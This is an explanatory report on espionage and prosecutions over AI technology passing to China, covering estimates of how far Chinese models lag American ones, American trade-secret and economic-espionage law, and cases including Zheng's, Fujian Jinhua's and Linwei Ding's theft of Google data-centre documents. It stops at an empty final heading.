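# Industrial espionage and insider prosecutions over AI technology transfer to China

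## How AI technology passes from one country to another

Industrial espionage is covertly obtaining a company's secrets for commercial or state use. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of the public debate about it concerns technology passing from American and allied companies to China. American prosecutors have charged engineers with copying their employers' files, and governments have warned AI companies about Chinese spying. Over the same years, Chinese developers have gone from more than a year behind the best American models to some months behind. It is unclear how much of that catch-up is due to theft, and it is not obvious how anyone could find out.

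Industrial espionage is a general description, not the name of an offence. Its usual target is a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors do not generally know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The person who takes it is often an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses access their employer gave them. Diffusion is a much wider term for the spread of technology from those who first have it to others by any route, lawful or not, including theft.

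### What there is to take

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called its weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights over a vast number of examples until it does its work well. Training requires hardware, know-how and data, and each can cross a border without the others.

A recipient of finished AI chips can install them and start training models, but a finished chip gives little help in making another. A rival's engineers can use the plans for a chip like Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which is designed for training and running AI models, to copy good choices and avoid dead ends, provided that a factory can manufacture the result. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and one faulty part can hold up the rest. A recipient of data-centre and networking know-how can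 therefore get more useful work out of the chips it already owns.

Training methods cover which data to use and in what order, which settings work, and which experiments failed. A developer who learns them can bring a model to a given level of ability with fewer wasted training runs. A developer who obtains the data itself (text, computer code, and worked solutions to problems) can use it directly to train another model.

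A model's weights are the finished product, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can immediately run or modify the model without paying for its training. The weights are also easy to move. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. However, they do not contain an account of how to build the next model.

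To put the other parts of AI technology to use, a developer needs experienced researchers. They have tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing and by working with others, and which documents do not fully convey. The value of a stolen item also depends heavily on what the recipient already has. For example, a recipient can do little with model weights if it has no chips, or with a networking manual if it has no network to build.

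### Unlawful, contested and lawful routes

Some unlawful transfers involve theft. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres. Other unlawful transfers involve no theft, as when a smuggler buys AI chips at full price and ships them to China in breach of American export controls.

The main contested practice is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. A developer might send millions of questions to a rival's chatbot and train on the answers. The rival's terms of service may forbid this, but breaching them is not automatically a crime, and the rival chose to sell the answers.

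AI technology usually passes from one country to another lawfully, for example through published research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone in any country could read the paper and build on it.

A single job move can transfer technology both legally and illegally. An engineer who leaves a Californian laboratory for one in Beijing and takes only experience has generally done nothing wrong. If the engineer also takes a folder of design files, that is theft, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the experience or the files helped the new employer. A route's legality also doesn't indicate its importance, since a published paper may transfer more technology than a stolen document.

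### How far behind China is

Catch-up here means that Chinese models or hardware trail the best American ones by less time than before. For models, researchers usually measure this lag by combining results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score. In principle, if a Chinese model scores *S* on day *t*, and the first American model to score at least *S* did so on day *d*, the lag is *t* − *d*.

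Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Closed models are available only as a service from their developers. The open-closed comparison roughly approximates the national one because, as the research group Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models are closed.

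On this basis, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had since raised the best public score to 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by another 29 days by December 3 because a model's lag increases daily until a better one replaces it.

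The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking and related skills. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad), matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's work on the subject, dates that result to October 16, 2026. It also lists a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models had to follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

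Three months is near the low end of researchers' 2026 estimates. Much of the spread comes from differences in method, and part comes from timing, because Moonshot's two strongest models came out only in the second half of the year. When the first of them, Kimi K3, was released in July, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects judged that a gap people had put at six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

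Estimates of how far open-weight AI models lag behind closed ones depend partly on what counts as drawing level. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, the group resampled its results at random many times and recomputed every score. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this generous rule, the average lag was four months. When the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the average lag for the same models was six months.

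The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. A plausible reason, which Epoch AI also gives, is that open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using tasks from five domains. That is twice the average lag Epoch AI found for the same spring.

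Task length is another measure of the gap between open and closed models. The evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a trend to METR's data and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long at any given moment.

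Business Today (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. One month later, CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. The two findings are compatible, since improving a score by a few percent may take many months of work, but either one alone could mislead readers about the size of the gap.

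Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones over the longer run. Epoch AI compared the two countries' models from 2023 to about the end of 2025 and found that China lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. The gap has also narrowed in cybersecurity, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. It found that recent Chinese open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

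It is less clear how the lag has changed recently. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind on release, twice the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag seems to have fallen since early 2024 and now seems to be between three months and most of a year, depending on the skill and the test. Claims about how it changes from one season to the next are less reliable.

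### What the figures leave out

All these estimates measure from when a model becomes public. Laboratories often have their best models for some time before that, and they never make some of them generally available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders of computer systems, because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Five months after the announcement, the paper reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Those five months exclude the time Anthropic must have had the model before announcing it. Epoch AI expects such omissions to make the gap look smaller than it is. Chinese laboratories may also hold unreleased models, so outsiders cannot calculate the correction.

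A single model's score also doesn't measure how many copies a country can run or how many experiments its researchers can do. Both depend on computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China can therefore be three months behind in models and much further behind in hardware, and the theft of a chip design affects the hardware gap far more directly than the model gap.

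Comparison with "the best American model" also hides differences among American companies. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index, Franzen reports. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders in December by Raschka's count, about three months further behind than Kimi. Amazon can freely hire and buy chips in the United States, so distance from the leader evidently depends on more than access to American technology.

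The length of a lag does not show what caused it. A lag of 93 days could result from theft, published research, purchased chips or good engineering in China. Interconnects, for instance, attributed Kimi K3's strength to Moonshot's skill in scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and architecture. Estimating how much theft contributed would require knowing what left the American company and whether it reached a Chinese developer able to use it. Prosecutors can often prove what left, but it is harder to establish whether anyone used it, because the people who know have strong reasons to keep quiet.

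Even with complete knowledge of the theft, an analyst would still have to estimate how much later the developer would have reached the same point without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so the estimate has to rest on comparisons with what was already public at the time, with developers who had no stolen material, and with older espionage cases whose archives have since opened. The pace of the field also limits how much a single theft could explain. To stay three months behind a leader who keeps advancing, a follower has to match new advances several times a year, and one set of stolen documents is soon out of date. If theft explains much of China's position, then either the supply has been continuous or the stolen material stays useful for years.

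## Trade-secret theft and economic espionage in American law

American prosecutors usually charge the theft of AI technology under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Congress passed it after the Cold War, when legislators believed that spying was shifting from military secrets to commercial ones. The Act created two offences, theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) and economic espionage (§ 1831). For both, prosecutors must prove what the defendant did and what the defendant intended or knew, but not that anyone in China used the secret.

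### What counts as a trade secret

A neighbouring section, § 1839, defines a trade secret. Judges explain the definition to juries in plainer words, often taking them from model instructions that the federal appeals courts publish. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* is the version for California and other western states, and so for Silicon Valley. Under it, a jury must find that:

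1. people who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it by proper means;
2. the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret; and
3. the information has economic value because it is secret.

Almost any technical or business information can qualify, including designs, methods and computer code. The first condition used to depend on what "the public" knew. The present wording is harder for prosecutors to meet, since every chip designer may know a technique that the public has never heard of. The second condition does not require the government to prove that the secret never leaked anywhere.

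Facts that an employee learns at work can be trade secrets, even if the employee carries them away only in memory, so an AI researcher who changes employers may not be free to reuse a memorised list of training settings. A novel combination of public facts can also qualify, so a laboratory's training recipe might be a trade secret even if each part of it had appeared in a published paper. An employee's skills, talents and abilities are not trade secrets, even if the employee developed them on the job.

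### Theft and espionage

The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* has two elements: the defendant's state of mind and a knowing act. The act can be stealing a secret or getting it by deception. It can also be copying, downloading, photographing or sending the secret without authorisation, so the owner may still have all the original files. Receiving, buying or possessing a secret that the defendant knows was stolen also counts, so the offence covers recipients as well.

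Section 1832 covers the same kinds of act, but the two offences differ in the other elements prosecutors must prove. The table draws on the statute's text and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014).

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
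| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| Injury to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know it will follow | No proof needed |
| Link to commerce | A product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No proof needed |
| Maximum penalty for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

*18 USC 1831* caps the fine for an organisation that commits economic espionage at $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided.

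Most disputes over § 1831 concern its list of beneficiaries. A foreign agent is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. A foreign instrumentality is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. Because sponsorship counts, the definition is much wider than state ownership and can cover a private start-up with enough government backing.

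Attempts and conspiracies are also offences, even if the information was not a trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was. Someone with that belief who agrees to steal a file for a foreign government, and takes a step towards doing so, can be guilty even if the file contains nothing secret.

### Zheng and the volunteer spy

Xiaoqing Zheng developed seals for steam turbines at the power division of General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York. In 2015 and 2016 he helped start two companies in China to make turbine seals, one of them with a nephew there. He told GE that he had registered a small company to supply parts for aircraft engines. GE saw no immediate conflict of interest but warned him to be extremely careful not to use its proprietary information.

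In 2017, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng*, Zheng emailed GE files to himself and to his nephew, whom he told to delete everything after downloading it. To get files out of GE's system, he encrypted them and hid them inside ordinary pictures, a technique called steganography. GE's security staff found more than 400 encrypted files on his work computer and installed software to record his screen. In July 2018 the software recorded him encrypting 40 files on the design and testing of seals, which he hid in a picture of a sunrise. He emailed the picture to his private address with the subject line "nice view" and flew to China the next day.

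In 2022 a jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. He appealed, arguing that § 1831 applies only where a foreign government has sponsored or coordinated the intelligence activity. The argument had some basis. In a 1996 statement, the bill's Senate managers told enforcement agencies not to use the section against foreign corporations without evidence of such activity. The comment on the Ninth Circuit's model instruction uses the same phrase in advising judges to give the instruction when there is such evidence.

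The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, rejected the argument in August 2024. Section 1831 mentions a foreign government only as the party the defendant intends or expects to benefit, so prosecutors need not prove that the government did anything. The judges read the Senate statement as expressing concern about foreign companies with no government tie, and at most as advice to prosecutors. They wrote that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited and handled" by a foreign state. The ruling does not bind courts in California, where the comment still stood in August 2026. However, the Ninth Circuit's own list of elements does not include state sponsorship either.

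The judges also read "benefit" broadly, to include strategic, tactical and reputational benefits as well as economic ones. A defendant who hopes to get rich may also intend to benefit a government. They found that the jury could have connected Zheng to the Chinese state in two ways.

One was through industrial policy. China's five-year plan for the period and its Made in China 2025 programme both prioritized turbines. Zheng's companies cited those policies when they sought money from local governments, and an application found on his computer put the cost of one project at about 620 million yuan. The GE files concerned the kind of product his companies wanted to make. The other was through foreign instrumentalities. The jury could have decided that Zheng's own companies were instrumentalities because the government sponsored them. It could also have counted two public universities and a research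 institute within a state-owned group, with which the companies had signed or drafted agreements.

This reading could cover many founders. An expert witness at the trial listed artificial intelligence among the fields that Made in China 2025 promotes, and local officials in China commonly support technology companies. Someone who copied an American employer's files, started an AI company in China and applied for subsidies would have done much of what Zheng did. But the Second Circuit asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted him, and it drew every permissible inference in the government's favour. Another jury or judge might see a businessman quoting official slogans to win a grant. A judge set aside Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in August 2026, also on the issue of intent.

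Zheng's jury acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on seven, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets under § 1832. Neither conspiracy charge required real trade secrets, so that rule cannot explain why the jurors agreed on the economic espionage conspiracy but not on this one. They may have doubted that Zheng meant to injure GE, which matters only under § 1832, though no outsider can know. Economic espionage carries a heavier penalty than trade-secret theft but isn't always harder to prove.

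The trial judge sentenced Zheng to 24 months in prison, below the advisory range of 63 to 78 months under federal guidelines. That range was based partly on an estimated $1,058,800 in profits that GE could have lost if the conspiracy had succeeded. Zheng argued that the actual loss was zero, but under the guidelines' commentary, the judge was to use the greater of actual and intended loss. The estimate does not measure what China gained.

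### A university as the beneficiary

Hao Zhang's case involved a state body that took part in the business itself. Zhang and a fellow engineer, Wei Pang, stole designs and processes for radio filters, which remove interference from a phone's signal. After finishing a doctorate in California in 2006, Zhang joined the American chipmaker Skyworks, and Pang joined its competitor Avago. They exchanged their employers' secrets and shared them with partners in China. In 2009 both became professors at Tianjin University.

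The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy* describes trial evidence that the university that hired the two men knew about the trade secrets and guided them in filing Chinese patents and setting up a shell company in the Cayman Islands. That company and a subsidiary of the university then formed a joint venture to manufacture the filters. Zhang also obtained American patents in his own name on technology he knew came from Avago.

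Police arrested Zhang in May 2015 as he entered the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Professors Among Six Defendants Charged with Economic Espionage*. Judge Edward Davila heard the case without a jury and convicted him in June 2020 on every count, including twelve of economic espionage. The judge found that Zhang intended to start a business in China with the stolen information and knew that it would benefit instrumentalities of the Chinese state, including the university, which was enough for an economic espionage conviction even without an intelligence service's involvement.

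The sentence was 18 months in prison and $476,835 in restitution to the two companies. At the time of the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy* reported that Avago's filter processes were based on more than twenty years of research. The restitution was small for that much research, which shows how poorly court-ordered sums measure the value of stolen technology. The evidence of a link to a state was stronger than in Zheng's case, because the university had a stake in the joint venture and knew where the technology came from.

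### When the state owns the company

Prosecutors could easily identify Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, as a foreign instrumentality because the Chinese state owned it, but they struggled to connect the company to the theft.

The files belonged to Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, and reached United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer that did not make this type of memory chip. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* sets out the facts UMC admitted. UMC hired Stephen Chen from Micron's Taiwan subsidiary and put him in charge of negotiating a deal to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua. Chen recruited two more Micron employees, who brought confidential files with them. When UMC's IT staff found Micron material on one recruit's computer, Chen approved two laptops that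 operated outside the company network. The other recruit used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules for the new chip.

These admissions are evidence that someone used a stolen secret, and the events were closely connected to Fujian Jinhua. Chen became Fujian Jinhua's president and took charge of its memory plant in the same month that Taiwanese authorities raided UMC. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecutors. UMC pointed out that the plea covered only one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. The Justice Department dropped the charge of conspiracy to commit economic espionage against the company.

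Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, nevertheless acquitted Fujian Jinhua on February 27, 2024 (Caixin, *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case*, 2024). She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that the company misappropriated Micron's data (Air Freight News, *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*). Her one-page order does not discuss her reasons (Daily Journal, *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*, 2024), so outsiders can't say which step of the argument failed. Chen and the two recruits, who knew most about the deal, never appeared in court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China.

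The acquittal is consistent with UMC's plea, because a supplier can use stolen files on a customer's project even if prosecutors cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt that the customer took part. But the plea does not prove that the Chinese state stole Micron's technology, which is how American officials described the affair at the time. The Deputy Attorney General said in 2020 that UMC had stolen the secrets to help China become self-sufficient in computer memory.

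Prosecutors had even less success against Pangang Group, the first Chinese state-owned company they charged under the Act. They alleged that Pangang paid Walter Liew, a Californian engineer, to supply DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. A court convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years. Pangang's trial did not start until July 7, 2026, after more than a decade of disputes over how to serve its summons and whether it had sovereign immunity. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department permanently dropped the case six days later without giving a reason.

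Pangang argued that it was immune from prosecution as an arm of the Chinese state. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that a company can have such immunity only if a foreign state directly owns a majority of it. The Economic Espionage Act has no such ownership requirement, so a theft on behalf of a state-linked company can count as espionage even when the company is not immune from prosecution.

### Sanctions without a trial

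Fujian Jinhua suffered most of its losses outside the courtroom. In 2018 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which cut it off from American chipmaking equipment. Its $6 billion plant was within months of full production at the time, and foreign suppliers and engineers left. This happened more than five years before the company was acquitted.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for sanctions aimed specifically at trade-secret theft. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the president must sanction a foreign person or company on finding that:

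- it knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets from an American person or company; and
- the theft is reasonably likely to cause, or has materially contributed to, a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

The statute also covers those who significantly supported the theft, entities that a sanctioned party owns or controls, and the chief executives and board members of sanctioned companies. A company faces at least five of twelve listed measures, such as a freeze on its American property, a ban on banking transactions or a place on the Entity List. An individual loses access to property in the United States and becomes ineligible for a visa.

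Sanctions under the statute require no prior conviction, and the beneficiary need not have any tie to a state. A private Chinese company that knowingly profited from stolen AI technology could face sanctions even if prosecutors could never prove economic espionage. The test is the seriousness of the threat to the United States. According to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, this test leaves the government wide discretion, and the statute's main advantage is that it applies to foreign beneficiaries whom American courts cannot easily reach.

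The Senate sponsors of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 were mainly concerned with China, but the government first used the law against a Russian broker. On February 24, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, a St. Petersburg company that resells tools for breaking into computers, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Eight of the tools came from Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, who stole them between 2022 and 2025. Each exploited a software flaw that had no fix, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). In October 2026 the government also applied the law to Chinese companies, including five linked to Linwei Ding, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*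 (2026) and ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

In the Russian case, Williams had already pleaded guilty to selling the tools to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency and been sentenced to 87 months in prison. The Treasury Department publicly identified the buyer as Operation Zero, and its sanctions cut the broker off from American banks without a trial. Such a sanction reflects what the government believes about a recipient, and an outsider who can't see the underlying evidence should give it less weight than a conviction.

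## What Linwei Ding copied from Google and what it was worth

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. From May 2022 he copied more than a thousand internal documents to a private account while he looked for work, and later for investors, in China. The files that prosecutors charged as trade secrets concern the infrastructure Google uses to train and run AI models. None of the charges covers model weights, training data or training methods.

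### Making thousands of chips work as one

A large model does not fit in a single chip's memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in those years, has 80 gigabytes, so the three terabytes of weights in a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about 38 H100s before any training began. A few dozen chips would also take far too long to process the training data.

Engineers therefore split the model across a group of chips, each of which does part of the calculation and passes its result to the next. They also run many copies of the model side by side on different training examples. After each step, the system averages the copies' adjustments, and no copy can start the next step until that is finished. Linking thousands of chips in this way, known as clustering, can cut a training run from years to perhaps weeks, according to the magazine The Wire China's account of Ding's trial.

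The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes what Google built for this purpose. Google designs its TPUs itself, and each has four main parts:

- the TensorCore, which does most of the arithmetic;
- the BarnaCore or SparseCore, which speeds up calculations in which most of the values are zero;
- an interface to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chip with data; and
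- the inter-chip interconnect, which carries data between TPUs.

Google puts several TPUs in a custom machine, fills racks with these machines and connects the racks into a supercomputer.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do similar work, but Google buys them, mainly from Nvidia. Google designs everything around them, including the machines that hold them and a system that supplies thousands of them with power, cooling and network connections.

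Machines exchange data through network cards. In an ordinary server, the central processor spends some of its time managing this traffic. Google's SmartNIC is a network card that takes over this work, and it contains a Google-designed component that moves large amounts of data with little delay.

Several layers of software control the hardware. Some manage the resources inside a chip or the communication between chips. Above these, the cluster management system decides which jobs run on which machines, and in what order. If it schedules badly, expensive chips sit idle. Ding's job was to write software that made GPUs run efficiently, which gave him authorised access to documents about the whole system.

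### The seven categories of secrets

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. The February 2025 indictment replaced those with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets:

1. Instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and implementation details for the four main parts of the TPU.
2. Documents on the design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems.
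3. Design documents for the software that manages a TPU's resources, handles communication between TPUs and assigns groups of them to jobs.
4. Documents on the design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems.
5. Design documents for the software that handles communication between GPUs and assigns groups of them to jobs.
6. Design specifications for the SmartNIC's fast data-transfer component.
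7. Design documents for the SmartNIC's networking software.

The first, second and sixth categories would mainly help a company that designs its own chips. A company that had bought Nvidia GPUs could use the fourth and fifth sooner, although Google wrote its software for its own machines. Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, proposed to sell cluster management software, so the third and fifth categories were closest to its business.

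### How much he copied

Prosecutors said Ding transferred 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. They charged only 105 of those documents as trade secrets. The Wire China reports that the charged documents total 2,425 pages and that the whole collection includes 4,374 screenshots. The charged documents were therefore about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages, and they averaged 23 pages each, about twice the average for the whole collection. Some press reports give 14,000 as the number of files, apparently confusing files with pages.

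The first upload, on May 21, 2022, contained 129 files. After two more rounds in the following months, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 files, including 55 of the 105 that prosecutors later charged. The last charged upload was on April 17, 2023.

Ding had kept notes on his work laptop since his first day at Google, on subjects ranging from chip networking to a self-help book. His lawyers described the copied material as personal notes to help him remember his work. That habit could explain why the files existed, but it explains less well why he moved them to a private account in batches. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he also downloaded the files covered by the charges to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

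### The dispute over secrecy

A trade secret must be unknown to competitors and reasonably protected, and Ding's lawyers challenged the 105 documents on both points. Defence lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Fondo said nobody at Google seemed to understand the company's system of confidentiality labels. As an example of needless labelling, another defence lawyer, Lora Krsulich, cited a cartoon marked "Confidential", Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports.

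Krsulich also argued that Google had disclosed much of the technology in patents. Patents are public, so whatever they reveal is no longer secret. But the settings, test results and workarounds that engineers record in internal documents can remain secret, because a patent can explain how a design works in principle without including them.

Prosecutors answered the first argument by listing Google's precautions. Google kept guards and cameras at its buildings, required two-factor authentication, logged file transfers and ran software to detect data leaving its network. Every employee signed a promise to keep the company's information confidential and took confidentiality training. The indictment also alleged that Google restricted the charged secrets to employees whose duties related to them, which is hard to reconcile with documents that more than 160,000 people could open.

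Information can still be a trade secret in law when many people have access to it. If they have all promised to keep it confidential, competitors may still know nothing about it, and the statute requires only reasonable measures to protect it. A company also has reasons to let its engineers read one another's work. The defence had hired James Pooley, a trade secrets lawyer, to address such questions. Judge Vince Chhabria allowed him to describe good practice and the trade-offs companies face, but not to assess what Google had done, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025).

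The government relied on experts, including a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to address whether outsiders knew the technology (Eslinger, 2026, *Stolen Google AI Info Valuable To Rivals And China, Jury Told*). A government expert testified that the technology was not publicly available and was extremely valuable to competitors (Miller, 2026, *Google data center technology extremely valuable, not public, US jury told*).

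The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts on January 29, 2026, after about three hours. Chhabria later set aside the espionage convictions, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The prosecution did much less well when jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they found to be stolen trade secrets. According to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers said the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged secrets unproven, which leaves fifteen. The total of 112 equals the 105 documents plus the seven categories, so the form may have listed each category as a separate secret, but this is a guess.

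Fifteen secrets were enough to convict Ding on every count, because one proven secret in a category could support the count for that category. The other 97 alleged secrets may not have been public either, since a juror could have thought that Google protected a document poorly or that nobody had shown why its secrecy was valuable. Even so, the result makes the size of the collection a poor guide to how much of it was secret. When the Justice Department announced the verdict, it put the stolen material containing trade secrets at more than two thousand pages, roughly the whole charged set.

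Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial, arguing in part that prosecutors should have identified which parts of each document were secret. The Justice Department replied that the defense misunderstood both the law and the secrets at issue, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026). Chhabria refused the request in June 2026 and left only the question of espionage for a later ruling, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Ding is appealing.

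### What the files could have done for a competitor

Prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that, according to the government's experts, the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. She said Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars on that process.

Steve Novak, a chip engineer who testified for the defence, told the jury he found it "very implausible that someone could replicate the whole system, or parts of the system". MLex reports that a second defence expert, Isaac Pflaum, had reached a similar conclusion before the trial, and that the government tried to exclude his testimony. Accounts of Novak's testimony differ on how much the files would otherwise be worth to competitors. Miller (2026), in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, reports that he said some of the information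 would be valuable to them. Eslinger (2026), in *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*, summarises the same day's evidence as "minimal value to competitors".

The experts mostly answered different questions. Novak considered whether the files were enough to rebuild Google's system, while the government's experts considered how much design work they would save. Both views can be right, and the jury could convict without rejecting either, since a secret can be valuable without being a complete blueprint. An estimate of the saving in months or dollars would have been more informative than either phrase.

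Krsulich compared the files to one piece of a complex puzzle and said their value lay in the billions of dollars Google had invested in building its systems. This is a good argument that the files alone could not produce a supercomputer, but a weaker one against the claim that they would help a company that could supply the money itself.

How much the copied files would help a company also depends on what was already public. Google's engineers had published a detailed paper on the first TPU in 2017 and an article in 2020 explaining the TensorCore, memory and interconnect of the second and third generations. In April 2023, the month of the last upload for which Ding was charged, they published a paper on the fourth generation, covering the SparseCore and a supercomputer in which optical switches connect 4,096 chips.

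So by the time Ding finished copying, a competitor could learn from published work what all four main parts of the TPU do, why Google chose them and how well the system performs. The second of the seven categories overlaps most with this material. The first covers the internal specifications and implementation details that a designer would need next. Each paper runs to about a dozen pages, while the charged documents run to 2,425, which gives some idea of how much the papers leave out.

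Google also later published part of what the third category covers, in a 2024 paper on how the software for the fourth-generation system detects failures and routes data around them. Ding's files would have given someone roughly a year's head start on those ideas over readers of the paper. The TPU papers do not cover the GPU systems or the SmartNIC, so they do not reduce the value of the last four categories. But the indictment describes all seven categories in general terms, so only a comparison with the documents themselves could settle how much was new.

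Evidence from Ding's job search in China suggests that Google's methods do not transfer easily. A recruiter passed on one employer's view that Google's systems were mostly developed in-house and highly integrated, so its staff might adapt poorly elsewhere. The employer was assessing a job candidate, but an engineer trying to use Google's software designs on a cluster of ordinary Nvidia machines would face the same difficulty.

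### No sign that anyone else received them

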